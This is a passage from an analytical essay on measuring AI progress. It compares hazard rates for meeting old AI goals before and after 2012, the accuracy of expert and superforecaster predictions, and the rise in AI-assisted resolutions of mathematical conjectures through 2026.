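With enough results, researchers can estimate α and compare gaps directly. Ho and colleagues found that benchmarks have become harder over time while models have become more capable, so harder benchmarks don't necessarily mean larger gaps. Their estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks. When nearly all scores are close to zero, they give little information about difficulty, and Ho and colleagues think the formula probably makes these benchmarks look harder than they are. A new goal's gap will therefore tend to look too large until machines start to do well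 on it.

Human working time offers a more intuitive scale. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with estimates of how long people need for the software tasks that each model can complete at a given rate of success. The two are closely related:

time in minutes ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58)

By this formula, GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, could handle tasks that take people about four minutes, and GPT-5, at 2.65, could handle tasks of about three hours. An eight-hour task corresponds to a capability of 2.91. Setting that task as a goal when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 would have left a gap of 1.31 units between the task and what machines could already do. Setting it when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 would have left a gap of 0.26, a fifth as large. Matching goals by human time therefore means matching this gap, not just the length of the tasks.

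How long a task takes people is most useful for judging how close machines are to doing it when the tasks compared are of one kind, and is a poor guide when they mix vision, calculation and writing. People read a clock in seconds, yet the best models in early 2026 misread about half the clocks they were shown. Computers, meanwhile, have long done in an instant arithmetic that would take a person days.

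For goals that differ that much, judges could rate the difficulty. They would see each goal with a description of the best systems when someone posed it, but not when, or whether, machines met it. However, judges who know the field know how chess and Go turned out, and are likely to rate a goal as easier once machines have met it. Using less famous goals from old papers would reduce this hindsight problem. Using predictions that experts wrote down at the time would avoid it, but those predictions don't separate the size of the gap from the expected speed of progress. An expert who expected a goal to take 20 years may have thought it was far away, or that progress would be slow.

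## Did goals posed before 2012 start to be met sooner after it?

Old goals are a cleaner test for a period effect than recent benchmarks, because nobody who set an AI goal in the 1980s knew what deep learning would make easy. If machines began meeting such goals more often after 2012, the cause would have to be something that changed in that period, not that people had started to set easier goals.

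Goals posed before 2012 are an imperfect test of this. Beating the best Go player meant much the same in 2016 as in 1985, but many other old goals had no exact threshold until recently. The 5.1% human error rate for object recognition, for example, dates from 2014, when machines were already close to it.

### Age, cohort and calendar year

A goal's hazard could depend on the year it was posed, how long it has been open, and the current year. But the year posed plus the goal's age always equals the current year, so a goal posed in 1985 must be 31 years old in 2016.

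Suppose that each of the three has a steady effect on the logarithm of the hazard h:

ln h = a × (year posed) + b × (age) + c × (current year)

Adding 0.1 to c and subtracting 0.1 from both a and b leaves the hazard unchanged for every goal in every year, because the changes cancel. No amount of data can therefore show whether AI progress is speeding up or whether newer goals are easier and all goals get easier the longer people work on them, so any answer rests on an assumption.

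This assumes that goals don't become steadily easier to meet simply because they are older. That seems reasonable, because the easy goals in a cohort are met first, leaving the hard ones. It could still be wrong, since researchers build on earlier work. A sudden jump in the hazard is easier to interpret than a steady trend, because steady ageing can't explain a jump at one date for goals of very different ages.

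### Thirteen old goals

The table below lists 13 well-known goals set before 2012. Two come from a list in computer scientist Raj Reddy's speech to American AI researchers, *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (1988). The last two columns give each goal's goal-years, the number of years it went unmet, before and after the start of 2012. Dates are whole years, and a goal that is still unmet gets 15 years in the last column.

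| Goal | Posed | Met | Goal-years before 2012 | Goal-years from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts: beat the world champion | 1959, Arthur Samuel's learning program | 1994 (disputed) | 35 | 0 |
| Chess: beat the world champion | 1958, forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1997 | 39 | 0 |
| *Jeopardy!*: beat the quiz show's champions | 2007, IBM project | 2011 | 4 | 0 |
| Go: beat a top professional | 1985, Ing Prize | 2016 | 27 | 4 |
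| Speech: transcribe conversations as well as professionals | 1992, Switchboard recordings | 2016 (disputed) | 20 | 4 |
| Translation: interpret a telephone call | 1988, Reddy's list | 2021 (disputed) | 24 | 9 |
| Object recognition: name objects as well as a person | 1966, MIT summer project | 2015 (disputed) | 46 | 3 |
| Proteins: predict their shapes with near-laboratory accuracy | 1994, first CASP contest | 2020 | 18 | 8 |
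| Winograd schemas: 90% correct | 2011, Hector Levesque's proposal | 2019 | 1 | 7 |
| Poker: beat professionals at no-limit hold 'em | 1998, proposal to use poker as an AI test | 2017 (disputed) | 14 | 5 |
| Driving: a car that avoids accidents | 1988, Reddy's list | unmet (disputed) | 24 | 15 |
| Household robot: do the chores in an unfamiliar home | 2006, RoboCup@Home contest | unmet | 6 | 15 |
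| Imitation: pass as a person in unrestricted conversation | 1950, Alan Turing | unmet (disputed) | 62 | 15 |
| Total | | | 320 | 85 |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Changing "big" to "small" changes what "it" refers to, and the reader needs some common sense to see why.

Some of the disputes are minor. The draughts champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew from the 1994 match because of illness. Machines beat professionals at two-player poker in 2017 and at the six-player game in 2019.

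The disagreement about cars matters more. Reddy's original goal was to cut the death rate from car accidents by 80 to 90%. In a 2019 lecture, *Grand Challenges of AI*, he counts it as met in 2005, when five driverless vehicles finished a desert race. Mani (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges*, judges it only a little more than half done. American road deaths per mile fell by 51% between 1988 and 2018, and Mani attributes part of that to airbags, seat belts and less drunk driving. Waymo has run taxis without drivers since 2020, but most cars still need a driver, so the table lists this goal as unmet.

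Whether AI has met the goal of imitating a human depends on how strict the test is. Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 machines would fool the average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. The table uses a harder test, a long conversation with an expert who knows what to look for.

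### Counting before and after

Machines met three of these goals in 320 goal-years before 2012, and seven in 85 goal-years since:

before: 3 / 320 = 0.9 per 100 goal-years

since: 7 / 85 = 8.2 per 100 goal-years

The rate rose about ninefold. With only ten successes the estimate is rough, and the 95% range for the increase runs from about 2 to 53 times. The true range is wider still, because the calculation treats the seven recent successes as independent. Six of them relied on deep learning, so to some extent they are one breakthrough counted six times. (The 2017 poker program did not use it.)

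Machines met all seven goals between 2015 and 2021, even though the goals ranged from 8 to 49 years old when they were met. If goals were met simply because enough time had passed, machines would tend to meet them at similar ages. The dates also suggest, then, that the period mattered and not just the age of the goals.

The next table changes the disputed entries one at a time, and then changes the list itself.

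| Change | Before 2012, per 100 goal-years | From 2012, per 100 goal-years | Increase | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 8.2 | 9 times | 2 to 53 |
| Car goal met in 2005 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 8 times | 2 to 36 |
| Imitation met in 2025 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 10 times | 2.5 to 60 |
| Speech, translation and object recognition still unmet | 0.9 | 3.5 | 4 times | 0.6 to 26 |
| Count starts in 1992 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 5 times | 1.1 to 28 |
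| Ten more goals from 1988, all still unmet | 0.5 | 3.0 | 6 times | 1.3 to 33 |
| Ten more goals met before 2012, after five years each | 3.5 | 8.2 | 2 times | 0.8 to 6 |

The result still holds after changes to any single disputed goal. Rejecting the successes in speech, translation and object recognition weakens it, but doing so seems too strict by now, since the dispute is mostly about when machines reached human level. Starting in 1992 excludes the early decades, when computers were far too slow for most of these goals, and roughly halves the increase.

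Forgotten goals are a more serious problem. Forgotten early successes matter more than forgotten failures, because counting them would raise only the pre-2012 rate, while counting the failures would lower the rate in both periods. There were certainly some early successes that people have forgotten. In 1961, for example, a program by James Slagle solved most of the first-year calculus problems it was given, and hardly anyone now lists that as a great AI goal. Adding ten such goals would make the increase after 2012 statistically uncertain, and adding about 40 would remove it. Forty is a lot, but there could have been that many in half a century of research.

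### Reddy's list on its own

A list written in advance avoids this problem, because nobody can drop the goals that turned out to be dull. Reddy's list had six goals for the following thirty years: a champion chess machine, mathematical discovery, a translating telephone, a car that avoids accidents, systems that learn for themselves, and machines that build copies of themselves.

Mani found that by 2021 only the chess goal had been met, though the translating telephone was nearly complete. The translation apps he looked at still had trouble with slang, figures of speech and technical language. AI had produced only minor results in mathematical discovery, but it has since proved major new theorems.

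The learning goal is harder to judge. One version was to read a physics textbook and answer questions about it. Reddy considers a similar challenge met in 2019, when a program from the Allen Institute for AI scored 90.7% on a New York science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds. Looking up text scored 58.1%, adding reasoning methods raised that to 72.2%, and adding large language models produced the rest of the gain. But the program answered only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, and Mani saw only moderate progress on the wider goal. Today's models pass much harder exams, so the goal has probably been met, though it is less clear when.

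If machines met Reddy's goals for learning in 2019, translation in 2021 and mathematics in 2026, then they met one of his goals in 129 goal-years before 2012 and three in 60 goal-years afterwards. The rate rose sixfold, from 0.8 to 5 per 100 goal-years, or fourfold using Reddy's own date for the car. Both increases are consistent with the longer list, but four or five successes are too few to rule out an unchanged rate.

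### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

A larger list comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. The researchers forecast when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The list was made after the rise of deep learning, so it can't be used to compare progress before and after 2012. But it includes the tasks that machines failed to do, and the forecasts give a standard for judging which tasks were done quickly.

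A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders would find that hard to check, because a lab may never try, so Levermore (2023) looked for public successes and judged that machines had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. The forecasts implied about nine by then.

In Levermore's table, the median forecast date had passed for eight tasks, allowing a year for a lab to do the work. Machines had met four of them, which is just what a median forecast should produce. They had also met six tasks ahead of the median date. Sorting the 32 tasks by field shows a much less even picture:

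| Field | Tasks | Met by February 2023 | Late and still unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, essays, code and explanations | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Images and video | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Speech and translation | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Games | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Physical robotics | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Songs and fiction | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematics and physics | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The late tasks were StarCraft II, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Five of the six early tasks involved language or code: transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, explaining moves in a game, and answering two kinds of open-ended question. The sixth was generating video of a scene from a new angle.

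Later in 2023, Alexander scored the same list in *Through a Glass Darkly* and added the high-school history essay, which machines wrote in the year researchers had forecast. He counts six tasks as early and six as late, but his table seems to show eight late tasks: three that machines met up to a year after the forecast and five that they had not met. *Atari early*, a post about the survey, counts beating professional testers at all Atari games as met years ahead of its 2026 forecast, although Levermore and Alexander both mark it as unmet. None of these differences moves the total outside Levermore's range.

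Levermore used Brier scores to check whether the forecasts were too slow or too fast overall. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the task was met and 0 if it wasn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Multiplying all their waiting times by 1.5 worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. So up to early 2023, machines met these tasks at about the pace the researchers had expected.

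That pace was slower than the record of famous benchmarks suggests. Meeting 10 of 32 tasks in six and a half years is a hazard of about 5.6% a year (4% to 9% over Levermore's range), whereas the well-known goals set since late 2023 were met at a rate of 48 per 100 goal-years. Some of the difference must come from progress since 2023, but it also matters that nobody chose these 32 tasks for being close to what machines could already do.

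No one has published a full scoring of the list since 2023, and a new one is needed. Researchers did not expect AI to meet the goal for the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, until about 2050. In November 2025, a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best student had scored 90.

### Later surveys

Katja Grace's group asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022, and the new forecasts were much less accurate. All 11 tasks that Alexander marks as met were achieved before their new median dates. ChatGPT, released a few months after the survey, could do five tasks that researchers had expected to take another four to ten years.

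The researchers also gave future dates for tasks that machines had already done, so this may not show a sudden burst of progress. They predicted that machines would win at poker in 2027, for example, though machines had done so in 2019. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. Alexander suggests that people tend to name a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. If so, the 2016 forecasts looked accurate partly by luck, and AI beat the 2022 forecasts as much because of this habit as because of its progress.

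The wording of the question also changes the answers. Researchers asked when AI would have an even chance of composing a Top 40 song said in ten years, but those asked how likely it was to happen within ten years said 27.5%. Whether a task counts as early or late can therefore depend on which wording is used.

The next survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reached 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and covered 39 tasks. The researchers gave all but six tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Among the 32 tasks repeated from 2022, the forecasts moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Yet for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, the forecast dates were still later than those given in 2016.

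The 2023 respondents may also have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem. Less than two years later, AI reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, although solving contest problems is a different kind of goal from solving open ones.

### Forecasting tournaments

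Tournaments use people with more practice at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some experts in the subjects and others "superforecasters" with strong records in earlier contests. Four of the tournament's questions about AI progress now have answers. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

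| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The same people were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't just cautious about technology in general. This is better evidence of a real surprise than the 2022 survey. Still, all four results reflect the same advance in language models, so they are not four separate tests.

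Forecasters seem to have caught up with AI progress for a while. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks. Then progress in 2026 was again faster than forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, begun in April, that asked how long a task, measured in human working time, AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best model at the time managed 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, and on 8 May a new model was measured at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

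A writer at the evaluation group METR described a similar experience on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). In January she predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, up from five, and she raised her forecast to over 100 hours. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

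Simon and Newell made the opposite error in 1958, when they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39. Two enthusiasts aren't comparable to a panel of hundreds, but the change from forecasts decades too early to forecasts often too late fits the rise in the goal count.

### Where less has changed

The rise since 2012 came mostly from perception and language. Machines met the goals for speech, translation, object recognition and Winograd schemas after 2012, while *Jeopardy!* is the only language goal among the 13 that they met earlier. Games changed less, since machines had already won at draughts and chess before they won at Go and poker. Progress on the games in the 2016 survey even fell behind the forecasts, though for some of them, such as Angry Birds, this may be because few well-funded labs have much reason to master them.

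Physical tasks show the least change. Neither the car goal nor the household robot goal counts as met in either period, and Reddy's self-copying machines have made only a little progress, according to Mani. The 2016 survey included three robotics tasks: folding laundry as fast as a shop worker, assembling any LEGO set, and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres. None had been achieved by early 2023, but only the laundry was overdue, because the surveyed researchers had expected it by about 2022 and the other two between 2024 and 2028. Robots have improved since, and some of these assessments may be out of date.

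## What do open mathematics problems show?

The list of thirteen old goals is short, and people disagree about when, or whether, machines met seven of them. Mathematics has hundreds of old goals with fewer disputes. A *conjecture* is a statement that somebody has proposed as true but couldn't prove. It usually has a known date, and a proof or a counterexample settles it, so nobody has to decide whether 85% is good enough or whose score counts as human level. Most famous conjectures also come from people who weren't thinking about AI, so they can't have chosen problems just beyond the reach of the latest systems.

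These conjectures were goals for mathematicians, so the interval ends when anyone resolves one, with or without a machine. This lets us estimate the hazard (the rate at which open conjectures are resolved) before AI could help and compare it with the hazard now.

The dates are still sometimes wrong. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used a language model to solve an open problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A few hours later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, someone else found that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper. Such mistakes are common with obscure problems and much less likely with famous ones.

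### The hazard before AI

In 2014, AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the years they were posed and resolved, and it updated the list in 2020. It then plotted how long they stayed open, using a Kaplan–Meier curve to account for those still unresolved. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that a constant hazard fits the curve closely, with a half-life of 117 years. At that rate, an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved each year (0.693 / 117).

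Bergal warns that remembered conjectures may not be typical. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody eventually solved it, which would make the estimated hazard too high. But the hardest problems may also be the most famous, which would make it too low.

The other main estimate grew out of a 2010 forecast in *New Scientist*. Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used 18 solved problems to forecast when somebody would settle "P versus NP", the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. They gave it about a 50% chance of being settled by 2024. Readers objected that a list of solved problems leaves out those that are still unsolved. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried again with Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures. They could date 144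 of them, of which 60 had been solved by January 2012 and 84 were still open.

Even with the open conjectures included, a difficulty remained. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year since 1850, roughly in step with the world's population and presumably with the number of mathematicians. As with AI goals, this growth makes short intervals more common in the record. At a hazard of h, the mean time to solution among solved conjectures is 1 / (h + 0.02). Doubling the hazard from 0.5% to 1% a year therefore shortens the mean only from 40 years to 33, which would be hard to detect with 60 solved conjectures. This is why Hisano and Sornette say that growth hides the true distribution.

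They also thought the list was missing many conjectures that mathematicians had solved within a few years or decades, because a problem usually has to stay unsolved for a while before it becomes famous. To reduce this bias, they dropped every conjecture that had been open for less than 20 years, which left 42 solved and 80 open. They then simulated lists in which the number of new conjectures grew by 2% a year and the times to proof came from one of four differently shaped distributions. All four matched the real data about equally well, so they kept the simplest, which gives each open conjecture a constant 1% chance of being solved each year.

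Their answer is easy to check by hand. Under steady growth, the ratio of solved to open conjectures equals the hazard divided by the growth rate, so

h = 0.02 × 42 / 80 ≈ 0.0105

or about 1% a year. But the calculation assumes a constant hazard from the start, so it can't show that the hazard was constant. Hisano and Sornette say only that their data don't rule it out, and that they would need a better model of growth to see whether mathematicians had become more productive.

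They also gave P versus NP a 41% chance of being solved by 2024, which looks like a mistake. That is the chance of a solution over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, at a constant hazard of 1% a year. Since the problem was still open in 2012, only the remaining 12 years count, which gives a chance of about 11%.

Before AI, a well-known open conjecture probably had about a 0.6% to 1% chance of being resolved in a given year. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve one conjecture from a list of 84 every year or two.

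### The Erdős problems

Less famous problems give a very different baseline. Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a small cash prize. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, and by August 2025 he had catalogued nearly 1,000. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" over the 20 months to that date.

The 111 solutions come to about 67 a year. The list had around 700 open problems at the start of 2026 and fewer before that, so the hazard was roughly 10% a year, at least ten times the figure for famous conjectures. AI had done little of the work. However, some of the 111 were old proofs that people had rediscovered. When a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 of the open problems, the model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. If the same proportion of the 111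 were new, there were only about 34 new solutions, and the hazard was nearer 3% a year.

DeepMind's team published those results in January 2026. Four new solutions from 700 problems is a success rate of 0.6% for one pass through a list, whereas AI Impacts' 0.6% is a yearly figure. In May another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. Part of that rise may come from the choice of problems, since the second team used only those already written in formal logic.

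People outside AI companies were also working through the list. On 4 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved a divisibility problem for Barreto and Price, and nobody could find an earlier proof. Bloom was surprised that, until May, most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models.

These problems suit language models unusually well. Most belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where the models have done better than in other branches of mathematics. They also range from easy to very hard, so a slightly better model can usually solve a few more. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, but Bloom was still adding problems, so those totals don't give a hazard for the year.

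AI also changes how hard people try to solve open problems. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped because there is no longer any point. If many mathematicians do the same, counting AI solutions will overestimate the rise in the hazard, because AI will solve some problems that people would otherwise have solved.

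### First Proof and the unit distance conjecture

An AI company that picks its own problems can pick ones it expects to solve. In the First Proof challenge of February 2026, eleven mathematicians instead chose ten problems from their own unpublished research and gave AI systems a week to solve them, as eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* describes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first claimed that an internal model had solved six, then said it had probably solved at least five.

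Five out of ten is far above DeepMind's 4 out of 700 a month earlier, but both the models and the problems were different. People had already solved all ten First Proof problems, so each was certain to be solvable with current methods. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that at least a couple had been open for years before their authors solved them. The rest may have been no harder than the problems a specialist routinely solves while writing a paper.

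The first historically important result came on 20 May 2026. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. Mathematicians generally believed the conjecture. An unreleased OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than it allows, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the question. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals.

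eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that a general-purpose model produced the proof while OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture. One machine result can therefore lead people to several more, so a run of related successes is weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

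In August OpenAI announced ten further results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as answers to problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least ten years. Each cost less than $2,000, but as the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out, OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether it solved ten problems out of twenty or ten out of two thousand.

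### Four thousand problems

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October 2026, did include the number of problems attempted. The company published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

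OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. One contained a sign error, and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer call normal for work at the frontier (*On mass-produced math*, 2026).

The success rate depends on what counts as success. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. They also report that 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean four days after the release.

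| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any solution or progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof by 10 October | about 156 | 3.9% |

The old figure of 0.6% a year counts only full resolutions, so it is better compared with 5.9% than with 9%, which would imply that the hazard has risen fifteenfold. The old figure also comes from famous conjectures that generations of mathematicians had attacked, whereas many of the 4,000 problems are known only to specialists, and some may never have had more than a few weeks of anyone's attention.

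If mathematicians resolved 0.6% of the open problems on a list each year, they would take about ten years to resolve 5.9% of the list. At 1% a year they would take six years, and at the 3% to 10% estimated for Erdős problems before AI, between seven months and two years. So the release equaled somewhere between seven months and ten years of ordinary progress, depending on what kind of problems the 4,000 were.

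Other models and other people also solved problems in 2026, so the hazard for the whole year must have been higher than the rate from this one release. But the model may have already solved most of the problems on the list that it could. Running it again for another three hours on each problem would probably solve far fewer.

### A fairer comparison

The best test would use a list made before AI could do research mathematics, such as Hisano and Sornette's, which had 84 open conjectures in 2012. If mathematicians resolved 1% of the remaining conjectures each year, about 74 would have been open at the start of 2025, and about 1.5 of those would be resolved over 2025 and 2026. At that rate, five or more would be resolved by chance only about one time in fifty, so if the actual number is five or higher, the rate has almost certainly risen.

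A recount would exaggerate the change if it counted conjectures settled by the same proof as separate successes. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, belongs on any list of open problems, and a proof of it would also prove weaker conjectures, such as the Lindelöf hypothesis of 1908.

A rougher version of the test is already possible. Leech and colleagues found that the October results included 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. At the old rate, mathematicians would resolve three to five of 500 famous problems a year. Even if only 63% of the 90 are full solutions, that is 57, or more than a decade's worth. The count also means that the model did better on prominent problems than on the rest. One would expect the opposite if its success came mainly from obscure problems that nobody had tried.

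There are two reasons for caution about the 500. The five-hundredth most important problem is much less famous than most of those on Wikipedia's list, so its hazard before AI may have been above 1%. If the models ranked the problems after the release, they may also have placed some higher because OpenAI had just solved them.

The seven Millennium Prize problems are a smaller but cleaner list. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. All were famous problems that mathematicians had seriously tried and failed to solve, and nobody could later remove the ones that turned out to be too hard. Grigori Perelman had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, by 2003. The other six were still open at the end of 2025. Two of them were solved in 2026, both with AI. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September,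 and the Riemann hypothesis was solved in November.

| Period | Goal-years at risk | Problems solved | Per 100 goal-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000 to end of 2025 | 157 | 1 | 0.6 |
| January to early December 2026 | 5 | 2 | about 38 |

The count starts in 2000, even for much older problems. The institute chose only problems that were still open that year, so counting earlier decades would add years in which none of the seven could have been solved.

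The first rate matches AI Impacts' figure, though the match is partly luck because the rate rests on a single success. If the hazard had not changed, the chance that at least two of the three solutions would fall in 2026 is about one in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a change, since the two recent solutions share a cause and 2026 is an interesting year to examine because they happened. Still, the hazard appears to have jumped, on a list of very hard problems that allow no partial credit and had already received much effort.

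### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is a formula whose zeros (the inputs for which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The relevant zeros are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the real part is always exactly 1/2. If he was right, the usual estimate of how many primes lie below a number x is off by at most about the square root of x.

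One of OpenAI's October manuscripts had already shown that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error to roughly x^(7/8), which is about a billion times Riemann's limit when x has 25 digits. Before that, mathematicians could exclude only a thin, narrowing region at the edge of the range.

The full proof came six weeks later. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper, and the next day independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a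 crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Few people expected this so soon. Williams notes that Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof, and that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

AI may not have been necessary to settle the Riemann hypothesis, though. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it months before Alpöge's announcement with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If the draft is correct, a person would have settled the 167-year-old problem at about the same time without AI, and the Riemann hypothesis would be weaker evidence that AI has raised the hazard. The evidence from the Navier–Stokes solution and the hundreds of smaller results would be unaffected.

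### Long intervals, high hazard

The problems that AI solved in 2026 had been open for a very long time.

| Problem | Posed | Resolved | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | 167 years |
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May 2026 | 80 years |
| Local smoothing conjecture | 1991 | October 2026 | 35 years |
| Navier–Stokes, as a prize problem | 2000 | September 2026 | 26 years |

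The local smoothing conjecture, which OpenAI's models proved, concerns how sharply waves can focus. The four mathematics problems that AI has solved took an average of 77 years from being posed to being solved. The ten goals that machines had met on the earlier list, from draughts to protein shapes, took an average of 27 years. Adding the four mathematics problems raises that average to 41 years. The average interval is therefore a misleading measure of progress, because it rose in AI's most productive year.

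The interval between posing and solving a problem depends on when it was posed as well as on the hazard, which is the yearly chance that an open problem is solved. Suppose the hazard suddenly rises by the same amount for every open conjecture. The conjectures solved that year are then a random sample of the open ones, so their intervals reflect only the ages of the open ones. With Hisano and Sornette's growth rate and hazard, open conjectures are 33 years old on average. Those solved in the first year after the rise would therefore also average about 33 years, whether the new hazard was 2% or 30%.

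A Kaplan–Meier curve can mislead here too, if it combines conjectures from all periods. The Riemann hypothesis would appear as a success at age 167, and the curve would drop steeply there because very few other conjectures remain in the sample at that age. Conjectures would seem to become easy when they are very old, even though the change came with the calendar year. Counting successes per goal-year in each period, as in the table of Millennium problems, avoids confusing age with calendar year. The Riemann hypothesis then adds 26 unsuccessful years to the first period and a success after less than one year to the second.

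From now on, short intervals between posing a conjecture and settling it can come only from conjectures posed recently or not yet posed. If every conjecture had a 20% chance of being settled each year, half of the new ones would be settled within about three years, while old ones settled at the same rate would still add intervals of 50 or 100 years to the record. Many of the shortest intervals may also go unrecorded, because a mathematician who can ask a model before publishing a conjecture will publish it as a theorem if the model quickly proves it. Only the conjectures that the model could not prove will be added to lists of open problems.

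## Did progress itself speed up, and when?

The burst of solved mathematics problems in 2026 suggests that machines were improving quickly, but counting met goals can't show how quickly. Hundreds of those problems may have been only slightly too hard for the models of 2025, and one modest improvement may have solved them all. To measure the speed of progress separately from how far goals were beyond existing models, researchers need a scale on which a task's difficulty doesn't depend on when it was set as a goal. METR has built one from how long tasks take people, and Epoch AI has built another from scores on dozens of benchmarks. Both show progress speeding up around 2024, but neither reaches back to 2012.

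### Difficulty in human working time

METR has people and AI models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's *time horizon* is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people.

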